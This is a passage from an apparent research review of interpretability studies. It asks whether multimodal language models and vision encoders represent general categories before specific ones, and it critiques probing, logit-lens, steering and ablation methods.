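Some early evidence that general concepts appear before specific ones came from convolutional networks, which process an image through small overlapping regions. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Bilal et al., 2017) reported that early layers could already separate broad groups of classes, while later layers separated the individual classes. *Hierarchical Nucleation in Deep Neural Networks* (Doimo et al., 2020) studied density peaks, which are regions where the activations of many photographs are close together. The early layers had a single peak. Peaks for broad groups formed in later layers, in an order that resembled the semantic hierarchy, and peaks for single classes appeared abruptly near the output.

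This is coarse-to-fine order in the taxonomic sense. But these networks were trained only to assign each photograph to a specific class, so their last layers had to separate the classes. CLIP and LLaVA learn from text, where the right description of a labrador may be "dog" or "animal". Their training doesn't force the last layers to be the most specific, so the result may not hold for them.

### Three ways of timing a concept

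One way to find out when a concept becomes available is to train a probe for it at every layer. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, did this for dog breeds in LLaVA 1.5 7B. They showed the model photographs of dogs, asked whether each image showed an animal, and trained probes to predict the breed from the last token's activation at each of the 32 layers. They left out coarse categories because telling animals from non-animals is so easy that the probes would hardly have reacted to changes in the question. Their results therefore can't show whether "animal" comes before "labrador".

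Yu and Lee's study shows how much a probe's results depend on wording. They trained the probes with one version of the question and tested them with others. Replacing "show" with "feature" lowered accuracy at layer 13 by about 40%, though accuracy recovered in later layers. The photograph still showed the breed, and a probe trained on the new wording might well have found it. When a probe fails, the information may be encoded in another direction rather than missing.

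Comparing levels also requires a correction for guessing. Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, use

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{100-\text{chance}}.$$

A probe can be more accurate for general concepts than for specific ones even when neither appears first, because chance accuracy is higher when there are fewer categories. Suppose the activations at some layer identify the class of 40% of photographs and contain no information about the rest. With 100 equally common classes, half of them animals, a probe for the class is right in 40 + 60/100 = 40.6% of cases, and a probe for "animal" is right in 40 + 60/2 = 70%. Yet both probes achieve exactly 0.4 of the possible improvement over chance.

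If the general level still leads after the correction, the errors must follow the hierarchy, with labradors confused with corgis more often than with trucks. But this doesn't prove that the model represented "animal" before "labrador", because an imprecise representation of "labrador" that could also fit "corgi" would produce the same lead.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output step to an intermediate activation $h$, which gives each vocabulary entry $w$ the score

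$$\text{score}(w)=u_w^\top\,\mathrm{Norm}(h).$$

Here $u_w$ is the output vector for $w$, and Norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output layer. When Neo and colleagues used it on image tokens in LLaVA 1.5, the tokens covering an object matched its name best on average at layer 25.7 of 33. Even at the best layer for each image, only 23.7% of those tokens had the name as their top word. Some had more specific words, such as "diam" (probably "diamond") and "cross" for the pattern on a sweater. But the top word is a poor guide to the order in which concepts appear, because "dog" can outscore "animal" for a token covering a labrador even if the activation represents both.

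In steering experiments, researchers add a concept's direction at one layer at a time and record at which layer this changes the answer most. The concept may first appear at a different layer.

These methods can place the same concept at different layers. Suppose that at layer 5 the activation is (1, 0) for animals and (−1, 0) for everything else, and that the output vector for "animal" is (0, 1). A probe at layer 5 classifies every photograph correctly, but the logit lens gives "animal" a score of 0 for all of them. If layer 20 turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), the lens first detects the concept there. Adding (1, 0) to the activation at any layer before this change alters the answer. Adding it afterward has no effect if the output depends only on the second number.

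The layer at which a concept appears may also depend on the token position. Neo and colleagues stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to an object's tokens and their neighbours. This had no effect in layers 1 to 10, but in layers 15 to 24 it made 18% of the previously correct answers wrong. A concept may therefore be readable in the image tokens well before it reaches the position where the model produces its answer.

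### One object on a grey background

In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) directly compared a general category (indoor or outdoor) with a more specific one (the type of scene). They tested LLaVA 1.5 13B and InternVL3.5 14B on 2,392 pairs of an object and a scene from 1,004 photographs. The indoor scenes were bathroom, bedroom, kitchen and living room, and the outdoor scenes were coast, forest, mountain and skyline.

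In the main condition, the researchers replaced everything except one object with grey. They asked the model to choose the scene from the eight options and, in a separate prompt, to say whether it was indoors or outdoors. A stove makes a kitchen likely but doesn't guarantee one, so the step from object to scene is an association. Only the step from scene to indoors or outdoors is a true parent relation.

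The table shows accuracy in percent and the gain after correcting for guessing. A guess is right one time in eight for scenes and one time in two for indoor or outdoor.

| Model | Scene | Gain | Indoor or outdoor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 58.6 | 0.53 | 93.8 | 0.88 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 53.4 | 0.47 | 85.0 | 0.70 |

The general question is easier for both models even after the correction. If LLaVA either recognised the scene or had no information, it would have answered about 76% of the indoor/outdoor questions correctly, but it answered 94% correctly. When it chooses the wrong scene, that scene must often still be correctly indoor or outdoor, such as a bathroom instead of a bedroom. Many objects fit several rooms, and when Vilas and colleagues accepted any scene in which the object occurs, accuracy rose to about 85% for both models. Guesses are also more likely to be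 correct under this looser scoring, so chance accuracy is higher than one in eight.

The general answer also doesn't seem to depend on identifying the object. In a third prompt, the models had to pick the object from eight names. When LLaVA picked the wrong name, it still got indoor or outdoor right in 88.7% of cases, but the scene in only 41.8%. For InternVL, the figures were 67.1% and 31.0%. The models also seem to use different cues for the two questions. The best predictor of a correct scene was how exclusively the object belongs to that scene, while the best predictor of a correct indoor or outdoor answer was the object's size in the image.

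Vilas and colleagues applied the logit lens to the object's image tokens at every layer to find where the two labels become readable. They averaged the correct label's three highest scores across these tokens, then used the AUC to test whether this average was higher when the model answered correctly. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trial has a higher average than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the average has no predictive value.

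The AUC for scenes was already 0.67 at the first layer in LLaVA and 0.63 in InternVL, and it peaked at about 0.8 in the middle to late layers. The AUC for indoor versus outdoor stayed below 0.5 through most of LLaVA and rose above it only in the last few layers. In InternVL, it started near 0.5 and rose to 0.85 around layers 25 to 28. The models answered the general question better, but the specific label seemed to be readable in their image tokens much earlier, which at face value is the reverse of coarse-to-fine order.

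### Could the logit lens have produced this result?

A fixed preference for some words can distort the AUC, because it doesn't compare the correct label's score with the wrong labels' scores on the same image. Suppose "indoor" always scores 2 and "outdoor" always scores 1, whatever the image. If the model answers correctly for 90 of 100 indoor objects and 98 of 100 outdoor ones, 10 of its 12 errors are on indoor objects, whose correct label has the higher score. The AUC is then 0.32, although the scores contain no information about the images. LLaVA's values below 0.5 could have arisen this way, so they don't show that its image tokens lack the distinction.

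The late rise in InternVL is better supported. The dataset has almost equal numbers of indoor and outdoor pairs, and InternVL answered 85% of them correctly. Given this, a fixed score for each label could produce an AUC of at most 0.79, which would happen if all the errors were on the label with the lower score. The observed AUC of 0.85 must therefore reflect something that varies from image to image. Object size could be part of it, because a large object has more tokens to choose the top three from, and both models did better on large objects.

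The same check can't confirm the early scene results. There are eight scene labels, and both models did much better on outdoor scenes than indoor ones. If words like "forest" simply score higher than words like "bathroom" at the first layer, the AUC there would be above 0.5 even if the model recognized no scenes. Some scene names also name objects, so a patch showing a mountain may score highly for "mountain" even if the model hasn't recognized the scene.

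There is also good evidence that the logit lens misses much of what early layers contain. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares each image token with the activations of words in real sentences instead of with the output vocabulary. The researchers ran about 3 million image captions through the language model and stored each word's activations at several layers. For a patch of a building, the closest match might be "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five closest words fitted the patch or the rest of the image.

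Across 15 multimodal models, this method gave a fitting word for 68% of image tokens, compared with 24% for the logit lens. In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained themselves, the logit lens stayed below 25% in the early layers, while the new method mostly ranged from 60% to 85% at all depths. A tuned lens, which applies a learned correction for each layer before the output step, was no better than the ordinary logit lens. Image tokens at the start of the language model most resembled text activations from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, so they are in a different format from the output vocabulary that the logit lens compares them with.

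But Vilas and colleagues used the same lens for both levels, so its weakness could explain the difference between them only if the lens were worse for "indoor" than for "kitchen". That is plausible, because people call a stove kitchen equipment, but few would describe it as indoor. LatentLens might not solve this problem, because its matches come from captions and will tend towards whatever level people use in them. Its judge also accepts a fitting word at any level.

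Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, offer a different correction. Their Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in an activation affects the model's final activations, averaged over many examples. If $J$ is the matrix of these average effects at a layer, the score becomes

$$\text{score}(w)=u_w^\top\,\mathrm{Norm}\big[J(h-\mu)\big].$$

Multiplying by $J$ converts the activation to the final layer's format. Subtracting $\mu$, the average activation for ordinary photographs, removes what all images have in common. Without that step, the top words for almost any picture are ones like "photo" and "image". The subtraction would also remove much of the fixed preference for certain words that could have distorted the AUC.

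Because $J$ can start from the vision encoder, the method also covers the encoder and the language model on one scale. Huang and Wang tested it on Qwen3-VL 8B with 128 photographs of 32 kinds of object. The objects' names became readable towards the end of the encoder, less readable at the start of the language model, and more readable again in its later layers. A concept can therefore appear twice, and a study that starts at the language model's first layer may record only the second appearance.

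Huang and Wang also found that one word captures only part of a concept. For the Canadian flag, "Canada", "Canadian" and the Chinese word for Canada were among the ten highest-scoring words, so a better test of "indoor" would include "inside", "interior" and "room". Huang and Wang didn't compare levels of category, so their lens hasn't yet been used to check the result of Vilas and colleagues.

The general label may also be missing from LLaVA's image tokens because the image comes before the question. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the image tokens are the same whichever question follows, and the model doesn't have to compute "indoor" at that stage. When Vilas and colleagues gave Vicuna 13B, the language model inside LLaVA, only the object's name, it answered the indoor/outdoor question correctly 99% of the time. LLaVA could therefore get "stove" from the image tokens and derive "indoor"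 at the end of the prompt. The general concept would then come later, at the position of the answer, and never appear in the image tokens.

One finding suggests that the object's tokens do matter for the general answer. Vilas and colleagues measured how similar these tokens were with and without the background. In LLaVA, greater similarity went with more correct indoor/outdoor answers, even after they controlled for size. Such objects may just be easier to recognise, but the finding is another reason not to assume that information is absent because the lens doesn't show it.

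### Colours, letters and objects in vision encoders

In LLaVA, any coarse-to-fine sequence could finish inside CLIP's encoder, before the language model processes the image. Even models without a vision encoder seem to start with a similar stage. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, studied Gemma 4 12B, where text placed before the image could influence the image activations from the start. Adding a caption hardly changed those activations until about layer 12 of 48, so the first quarter of the network appears to act as an encoder.

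In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) studied four 12-layer vision encoders. One was CLIP, two were trained without labels or captions (DINOv2 and MAE), and one was trained on labelled images. For each neuron in each layer, they recorded which of about 113,000 images activated it most strongly, then used CLIP to find the best description among 20,000 common English words. They kept only the neurons with an above-average match, a little over 300 of the 768 in each layer.

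Colours were the main category in the first layer and were almost absent by the last. Textures were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects and living things became dominant towards the end. The number of different concepts per layer roughly doubled from under 100, partly because many neurons in the early layers shared a label. For example, 19 neurons in the first layer of the encoder trained on labels were labelled "green".

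Dorszewski and colleagues describe this as a move from universal concepts to specialised ones, but a universal concept such as "green" is not a parent of a specialised one such as "elephant". Their categories also mix levels of generality, because "elephant" and "plant" both count as living things, so the growth of that category can't show whether general or specific concepts appeared first. They mention earlier work by Vielhaben and colleagues, who found that concepts in the early and middle layers of such encoders fit WordNet badly, while those in the last layer fit it well. If so, the whole taxonomy may appear late instead of starting with its most general terms.

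Karki and colleagues studied a different progression by training probes at each layer of CLIP to predict the letters, grammar and meaning of words shown in pictures. Information about spelling emerged early, grammar peaked in the middle layers, and meaning was clearest in the deepest layers. The pattern was weaker in DINO and MAE encoders of about the same size. A word's spelling isn't a more general category than its meaning, so this result doesn't show whether general categories appear before specific ones either.

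Their other experiment bears more directly on timing. They trained classifiers on photographs of objects and tested them on pictures of the objects' written names, and vice versa. In CLIP, recognition of photographs rose steeply from about 40% of the way through the network, and recognition of written words from about 60%. Transfer between the two rose noticeably only after 90%. A photograph of a horse was therefore recognisable long before its activation shared a format with that of the written word "horse". A method that looks for a concept through its name may detect the concept only at this later stage.

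### Where steering works best in Gemma 3

In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) used steering to study at which layers concepts appear. For each concept, they took 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and averaged the difference in activations at the last token. They then added this vector at one layer at a time while the model described other images. For each test case, they recorded the layer at which adding the vector brought the description closest in meaning to the concept.

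The table shows the results for Gemma 3. The success rate is the share of answers that named the concept, at the best layer.

| Kind of concept | Example | Success, 4B | Success, 27B | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | cat | 60% | 64% | Middle and last |
| Visual style | cartoon | 15% | 20% | Spread widely |
| Emotion | happiness | 90% | 87% | Middle |
| Abstract concept | justice | 30% | 36% | Late |

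In the last row, "abstract" refers to ideas such as justice and danger, which have no fixed appearance. "Animal" is more general than "cat" but isn't abstract in this sense, and the study didn't compare the two, so the row isn't evidence that general concepts come late.

The late peaks are also hard to interpret. Near the output, the difference between two activations at the last token largely reflects the word the model is about to produce, so adding it there may insert the word "justice" without involving any concept of justice. Deng and colleagues also used different kinds of image pairs, with edited pictures for objects, in which little changes except the object, and stock photographs for abstract concepts, which probably differed in many other ways. The layer profiles were similar for the two sizes of Gemma 3 but varied considerably between model families, so they don't establish a common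 order for multimodal models.

### What order the evidence supports

Most of these studies found a consistent order, but few of them ordered levels of category.

| Study | Models | Instrument | Earlier | Later | Levels of category? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilal and colleagues; Doimo and colleagues | Convolutional classifiers | Class separation; density peaks | Broad groups | Single classes | Yes |
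| Vilas and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5, InternVL3.5 | Logit lens | Scene | Indoor or outdoor | Yes |
| Dorszewski and colleagues | CLIP, DINOv2, MAE, supervised encoder | Neuron labels | Colours | Objects, living things | No |
| Karki and colleagues | Mainly CLIP | Probes | Spelling | Meaning | No |
| Deng and colleagues | Gemma 3 | Steering | Emotions | Abstract concepts | No |

There is reasonable evidence that general concepts appear before specific ones in convolutional classifiers, whose training requires them to end with specific classes. In CLIP and similar encoders, the evidence suggests that simple properties appear before recognisable objects, which doesn't settle whether "animal" appears before "labrador".

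Whether general concepts appear before specific ones in multimodal language models is unsettled. The study by Vilas and colleagues is good evidence that a model's better answers to general questions don't imply that it finds the general category first. It is weaker evidence that specific concepts appear first. In InternVL, the indoor/outdoor distinction becomes readable in the image tokens by layers 25 to 28, but the claim that the scene came earlier rests on low AUC values in the early layers, which preferences for certain words could have produced. In LLaVA, the logit lens results don't show whether a distinction is missing or stored in another format.

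## Which levels of the hierarchy does the model use when it answers?

When LLaVA answers that a photograph shows an animal, it may be using "animal", "labrador", or only fur and eyes, even if every level can be read from its activations. Attention patterns give initial evidence, because they show which parts of the image a word takes information from. Experiments that change the activations give better evidence. A model's answers also show whether it places a species it recognises in the right family.

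### From words to patches

The weights that an attention head gives the image tokens when it processes a word form an attention map, which researchers can draw over the picture. If the head computes a vector $q$ for the word and a vector $k_p$ for each token $p$, both of length $d$, the weight on token $p$ is

$$\alpha_p=\frac{\exp(q^\top k_p/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m\exp(q^\top k_m/\sqrt d)}.$$

The map picks out patches, not concepts. To get from one to the other, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VisualScratchpad*, train a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on the patch vectors in CLIP's image encoder. They average a word's attention map over all heads and layers of the language model, then use it to weight the features. If $z_{pf}$ is the strength of feature $f$ on patch $p$, the feature's score for the word is

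$$s_f=\sum_p\alpha_p\,z_{pf}.$$

Suppose a photograph of a labrador has only three patches and the model has just written "dog". The remaining 0.1 of the attention goes to other words.

| Patch | Attention | "Dog" | "Labrador" | "Grass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Body | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Lawn | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Plain average | – | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Weighted score | – | 3.2 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

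Weighting by attention moves "grass" from first place to last, which is the purpose of the method. But although "labrador" ranks slightly above "dog", that doesn't mean the model used the breed. Attention gives each patch a single weight, which applies equally to all its features. If "labrador" were half as strong as "dog" on every patch, it would rank below "dog" for any attention map. The strengths of different features also aren't on a common scale. And a head passes on only some of the information in a patch, so one head could take "dog" and another "labrador" from the same patch with the same weight.

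Lim and colleagues also group features whose scores rise and fall together over the words of an answer. For an underwater photograph, they found four groups, which matched the four main topics of the model's caption. These groups link features to topics but don't place one concept above another.

### Heads, regions and links

Averaging over heads could hide a few that specialise in one level. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*. They split 1,409 visual reasoning problems into 5,744 smaller questions and labelled each with one of eight functions, such as recognising colours and shapes, recognising objects and scenes, or arithmetic. Then they trained probes to predict a question's function from the output of a single head. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the probes reached 90% accuracy for fewer than 7%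 of heads.

Jiang and colleagues next suppressed the best 10% of heads for each function and compared this with suppressing the same number of random heads. On recognising objects and scenes, Qwen2.5-VL 3B scored 86% with random heads suppressed and 17% with the selected ones suppressed. For the smaller Gemma 3n model, the scores were 68% and 63%, so the selected heads hardly mattered more than random ones. They also describe a hierarchy of processing steps, in which heads for simple functions influence heads for complex ones. The function "recognising objects" covers both "animal" and "labrador", so the study can't show whether different heads handle these two levels.

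A tree built directly from attention, by repeatedly merging the patches that attend to each other most, would contain parts and wholes. In the photograph of the labrador, an ear would join the head, the head would join the rest of the dog, and the dog would join the lawn. Every node would be a region of the picture, so the tree couldn't separate "dog" from "labrador", because they cover the same patches.

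Another approach is to split CLIP's image embedding into contributions from its attention heads and other components, which add up to the embedding apart from some rescaling. Comparing each contribution with text embeddings can link a head to a concept such as colour, but the sum doesn't arrange these concepts in a hierarchy. Finding a taxonomy requires comparing concepts across many photographs. Wittenmayer and colleagues do this with co-activation, which doesn't involve the language model's attention.

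### Does attention explain the answer?

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace found that text classifiers could often make nearly the same prediction with very different attention weights, and concluded that the weights don't explain the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the model's own weights can still be informative even if other weights would produce nearly the same prediction. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026), Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues avoid the dispute by blocking attention to the image and measuring how much accuracy falls.

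Osaka and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL 32B to count objects. When it answered directly, blocking attention from the question to the image lowered accuracy, but blocking attention from the answer to the image had no observed effect. The model had evidently collected what it needed while processing the question. An attention map drawn from the answer word, as in *VisualScratchpad*, could therefore highlight the right patches even though the answer no longer depended on them. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, blocking attention during the answer did lower accuracy. They also note that unchanged accuracy doesn't prove the information is unused, since the model may obtain it by another route.

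### Removing and adding concepts

Lim and colleagues check their rankings by setting features to zero. With the underwater photograph, removing one group of features deleted its topic from the caption and left the other topics in place. In another example, LLaVA-NeXT 8B wrongly answered that an elderly person with a walker was sitting. Features for chairs and sitting were active, and after two rounds of removing them the answer changed to "standing". The model also described a duck when given a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, although rabbit features were active too. Weakening the duck features and strengthening the rabbit features changed the answer to a rabbit.

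These cases show that a feature can be active without deciding the answer, and that editing features can change the answer. Lim and colleagues report neither success rates nor a comparison with removing random features, so it isn't clear how often such edits work. They also warn that after one feature is removed, the concept may return through a related one. This is a serious problem for any test that tries to remove one level of a hierarchy.

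Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, edited ImageNet classes inside the language model of LLaVA-NeXT 7B. For a pair of classes $A$ and $B$, they averaged the activations of the image tokens over photographs of each class and took the difference,

$$v=\bar h_B-\bar h_A.$$

They then added a multiple of $v$ to every image token at one layer while the model answered questions about a photograph of $A$. GPT-4o mini rated how far the answer had moved towards $B$ and whether it was still coherent, and people largely agreed with its ratings. A larger multiple moves the answer further towards $B$ but eventually makes it less coherent, so the results form a curve instead of a single success rate.

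The edits worked best in early layers. When the researchers pushed a photograph of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic but kept the outdoor setting. Control vectors computed from the class names did no better than random vectors. This agrees with Krojer and colleagues' finding that image tokens are in a different format from the output vocabulary.

Rajaram and colleagues also found that erasing all image tokens after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the descriptions. They conclude that the model has moved the image information into the text tokens by then. But a coherent description can be wrong. Neo and colleagues found that some of LLaVA 1.5's answers still depended on the image tokens in layers 15 to 24.

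The class vectors don't separate the levels of the hierarchy. In the geometry that HCEP assumes, a labrador's activation is the sum of an "animal" part, a "dog" part and a breed part. Subtracting a corgi's activation cancels the shared "animal" and "dog" parts and leaves only the breed difference, whereas subtracting a truck's leaves all three parts. Rajaram and colleagues chose their pairs at random, and because about 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, only about 1.4% of such pairs consist of two dogs. Repeating the experiment with pairs at chosen distances in WordNet would show how well an edit can change one level while keeping the levels above it.

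### Steering through one feature or a whole group

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA 1.5 7B by fixing one feature of CLIP's image encoder at a chosen value on every patch, without changing the language model. When they set the "pencil" feature to a high value, the model answered a request for a love poem with a poem about pencils.

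In a broader test, the model named what was in the image in one word. The score was the CLIP similarity between that word and the photographs that most strongly activate the feature. With a blank white image and 1,000 different features, the similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259. With 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ten features, it rose from 0.211 to 0.263. For comparison, a class name has an average similarity of 0.283 with a photograph of its own class and 0.185 with a random photograph.

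Pach and colleagues describe the first result as an improvement of about 22% over the score without steering. The gain is 48% of the range from 0.185 to 0.283. That is a substantial effect, but an average similarity doesn't show how many features worked. It also doesn't show the level of the answer, since "dog" and "labrador" would both be similar to pictures of labradors.

Their suppression examples provide a little more evidence about levels. As they lowered the "knife" feature, the model first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out. When they lowered the "laptop" feature, it first described a computer monitor. "Utensil" is a broader category than "knife", though the material was wrong, while a monitor is a related object at a similar level to a laptop. If specific concepts depended on general ones, we might expect removing "laptop" to leave something like "computer",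 but two photographs are too few to establish a pattern.

Zhao and colleagues measured how often steering succeeded for groups of sibling features from their cascade in Qwen3-VL 4B. They tested ten groups with 100 COCO photographs each, and four language models judged whether the concept had appeared in the answer or disappeared from it. The table gives the average success rates in percent.

| What the researchers changed | Adding the concept | Suppressing it |
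|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Random concepts | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Matching group from a nested dictionary | 40.9 | 23.6 |
| Best single feature | 59.9 | 34.1 |
| Whole group | 71.0 | 40.1 |

All four judges rank the methods that have a target concept in the same order. Steering the whole group beats steering the best single feature by 11 points when adding a concept and by 6 when suppressing one. However, many of these groups seem to contain near-copies of one feature. If each feature in a group receives its own push, steering four copies is like pushing one feature four times as hard. The group's advantage could then come from the size of the change. A fair control would give the single feature the same total push.

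Even changing the whole group failed to suppress the concept in 60% of cases, while random changes suppressed it in 12%. Because the experiment changed all the children together, it doesn't show what happens to "vehicle" when only "truck" is removed.

### The asymmetric removal test

If a model recognises labradors partly by recognising dogs, removing the concept "dog" should make its answers about labradors worse, while removing "labrador" should leave its answers about dogs intact, because recognising a dog doesn't require identifying its breed. Measuring which features are active together, as Grandien and colleagues do with activation implication, can't test this because it doesn't change the activations.

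The prediction is useful because other ways of using the two concepts would give different results.

| Removed | Question | "Labrador" depends on "dog" | "Dog" inferred from "labrador" | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | Is it a labrador? | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| "Labrador" | Is it a dog? | Survives | Fails | Survives |

The middle case is plausible for a multimodal language model, which might get only the breed from the image tokens and infer "dog" from it. The model would then represent the hierarchy but use it from the specific concept to the general one.

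The result can depend on how researchers remove a concept. The labrador in the earlier example is at (1, 1), where the first number represents "dog" and the second represents the breed. If the autoencoder has a separate feature for each, removing "dog" leaves (0, 1), and removing the breed leaves (1, 0), an ordinary dog. But if a "labrador" feature has absorbed "dog", the "dog" feature is inactive and removing it changes nothing, while removing "labrador" removes both concepts and leaves (0, 0). The same model would therefore pass the test with the first autoencoder and appear to work in the opposite direction with the second.

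It would be safer to define the directions from photographs. The direction for "dog" could be the difference between photographs of dogs and photographs of other animals, and the direction for "labrador" the difference between photographs of labradors and photographs of other dogs. Pach and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues suppress a direction by pushing it below zero, but researchers should remove it instead, because a negative value adds something new.

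The questions need controls too. Recognising a breed is harder than recognising a dog, so almost any damage to the model will degrade answers about labradors more than answers about dogs. Removing random directions of the same size would measure this effect. Removing "labrador" should also leave answers about corgis unchanged, and removing "dog" should leave answers about cats unchanged.

None of the image experiments above makes this comparison, but *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) covers part of it in text models by comparing the words that parent and child features make more likely. Its coverage score is the share of the children's promoted words that the parent also promotes. The average score for a single child was within 0.02 of the score for all children together, so the parent's effect wasn't limited to one child's words. This fits a hierarchy,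 in which adding "dog" should make "labrador" more likely, but it doesn't show what happens when "dog" is missing.

Sakata and colleagues removed a parent concept when they replaced France with Germany at the word "Paris". But they scored only the country names, so the result doesn't show whether the model still recognised Paris.

Two other studies of text models removed larger parts of the activations. *H-Probes* (2026) removed the subspace from which a probe could read distances between nodes of a tree. On artificial tree problems, this reduced accuracy about as much as removing the six directions along which the model's reasoning activations varied most. The evidence was weaker on other tasks. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified a subspace that Llama 3.1 70B relies on to turn descriptions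 into names, such as "Earth's natural satellite" into "moon", and compared it with random subspaces of the same size. Both studies are evidence that models use structured information, but removing a whole subspace removes every level at once.

Designers can also build part of the asymmetry into a model. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) concerns classifiers that base their decisions on scores for named concepts. In an ordinary classifier of this kind, switching off "animal" leaves its child concepts on. The paper proposes a model with a rule that switches off all the descendants too. This makes the model easier to correct, but because the rule is built in, the result isn't evidence that models learn such a dependence by themselves.

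### Right about the species, wrong about its class

A simpler way to look for a hierarchy is to ask the model about every level. *The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) does this with about a million four-option multiple-choice questions, based on six taxonomies from four image datasets. For a photograph of a plant, separate questions ask for its phylum, its class and so on down to the species. To make each question hard, the wrong options are the three incorrect names from the same level that SigLIP considered most similar to the photograph.

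Their main score, hierarchical consistent accuracy, counts a photograph only if the model gets every level right:

$$\mathrm{HCA}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{L_i}\mathbf 1\big[\text{answer } j \text{ about image } i \text{ is correct}\big].$$

$N$ is the number of photographs and $L_i$ the number of levels for photograph $i$. The score can't be higher than the accuracy at the most specific level, which Tan and colleagues call leaf accuracy.

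The largest Qwen2.5-VL model, with 72 billion parameters, chose the right species for 55.0% of plants but got the whole path right for only 32.8%. So even when it got the species right, it made a mistake higher up about 40% of the time. The error rate at each level can be much lower than that, because one mistake makes the whole path wrong. With five levels above the species, a model that was independently right 90% of the time at each would get all five right only about 59% of the time ($0.9^5\approx0.59$).

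The next table compares a smaller open model with OpenAI's GPT-4o. All figures are percentages, and the third column of figures is the second divided by the first. For the last column, Tan and colleagues replaced the photograph with the name of its most specific category, so answering required only knowledge of the taxonomy.

| Model | Taxonomy | Leaf accuracy | Whole path | Whole path when leaf is right | Whole path, text only |
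|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | iNaturalist animals | 41.3 | 19.4 | 47 | 52.1 |
| | iNaturalist plants | 41.6 | 17.7 | 42 | 64.2 |
| | ImageNet artefacts | 85.2 | 16.5 | 19 | 35.1 |
| | ImageNet animals | 80.0 | 56.0 | 70 | 68.1 |
| | CUB birds | 65.5 | 43.8 | 67 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4o | iNaturalist animals | 63.8 | 43.0 | 67 | 96.9 |
| | iNaturalist plants | 63.0 | 35.5 | 56 | 96.7 |
| | ImageNet artefacts | 86.1 | 27.6 | 32 | 42.3 |
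| | ImageNet animals | 85.5 | 67.7 | 79 | 89.6 |
| | CUB birds | 87.3 | 82.0 | 94 | 98.8 |

Some of the correct species answers are lucky guesses. If Qwen2.5-VL 7B either recognizes a plant or picks one of the four options at random, nearly half of its correct species answers are guesses, and it can't be expected to get the higher levels right for those plants. GPT-4o made a mistake at a higher level for 44% of the species it got right. Under the same assumption, only about a fifth of its correct species answers were guesses, so guessing would not explain all of these mistakes.

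Both models usually recognise the artefacts, but they do badly on questions about them even without pictures. WordNet's upper terms for artefacts include words such as "instrumentality", which people seldom use for a chair or a hammer. A wrong answer may therefore be due more to an unfamiliar term than to ignorance of what the object is.

### Is the language model the weak point?

Tan and colleagues argue that the language model is the main reason open multimodal models answer inconsistently across levels of a hierarchy. They first rule out other causes. Different prompts helped little, even ones that asked for step-by-step reasoning or supplied the whole bird taxonomy. Linear probes trained on the image vectors gave more consistent answers than Qwen2.5-VL 7B itself, whether the vectors came from the vision encoder, the adapter or the last layer of the language model. The probes had the advantage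 of training on labelled photographs, but they show that the information was still present in the last layer.

The most direct evidence comes from the text-only tests, in which the open models failed on many paths even when given the correct name. The original language models did about as badly or worse before they were trained with images, so that training didn't cause the failures. On ImageNet animals and CUB birds, Qwen2.5-VL 7B's answers about photographs it recognised correctly were about as consistent as its answers about names.

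Training the model on questions about plants raised the share of fully correct paths by 20.7 points for text and 11.7 for photographs. Tan and colleagues take the larger gain for text as further evidence of a bottleneck in the language model. The difference between the gains mostly disappears after dividing by leaf accuracy, because consistency on correctly recognised photographs rose from 42% to 62%. This supports their main claim in a different way, since learning the taxonomy seems to have helped equally with names and with recognised photographs.

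It is less clear what the language model lacks. Tan and colleagues trained probes on its activations for plant names, and the probes recovered the taxonomy almost perfectly in the deeper layers. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the hierarchy but can't use it to answer. However, with only 4,271 plant species and 3,584 numbers in each activation, a linear probe could fit almost any way of sorting the names. Near-perfect scores are therefore evidence of an encoded hierarchy only if the probes were tested on species left out of their training.

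They also found that Qwen2.5 7B has the right angles Park and colleagues predicted, but the model still answered many of the questions wrongly. This arrangement therefore doesn't guarantee that a model uses the hierarchy correctly, although right angles were already weak evidence of a hierarchy.

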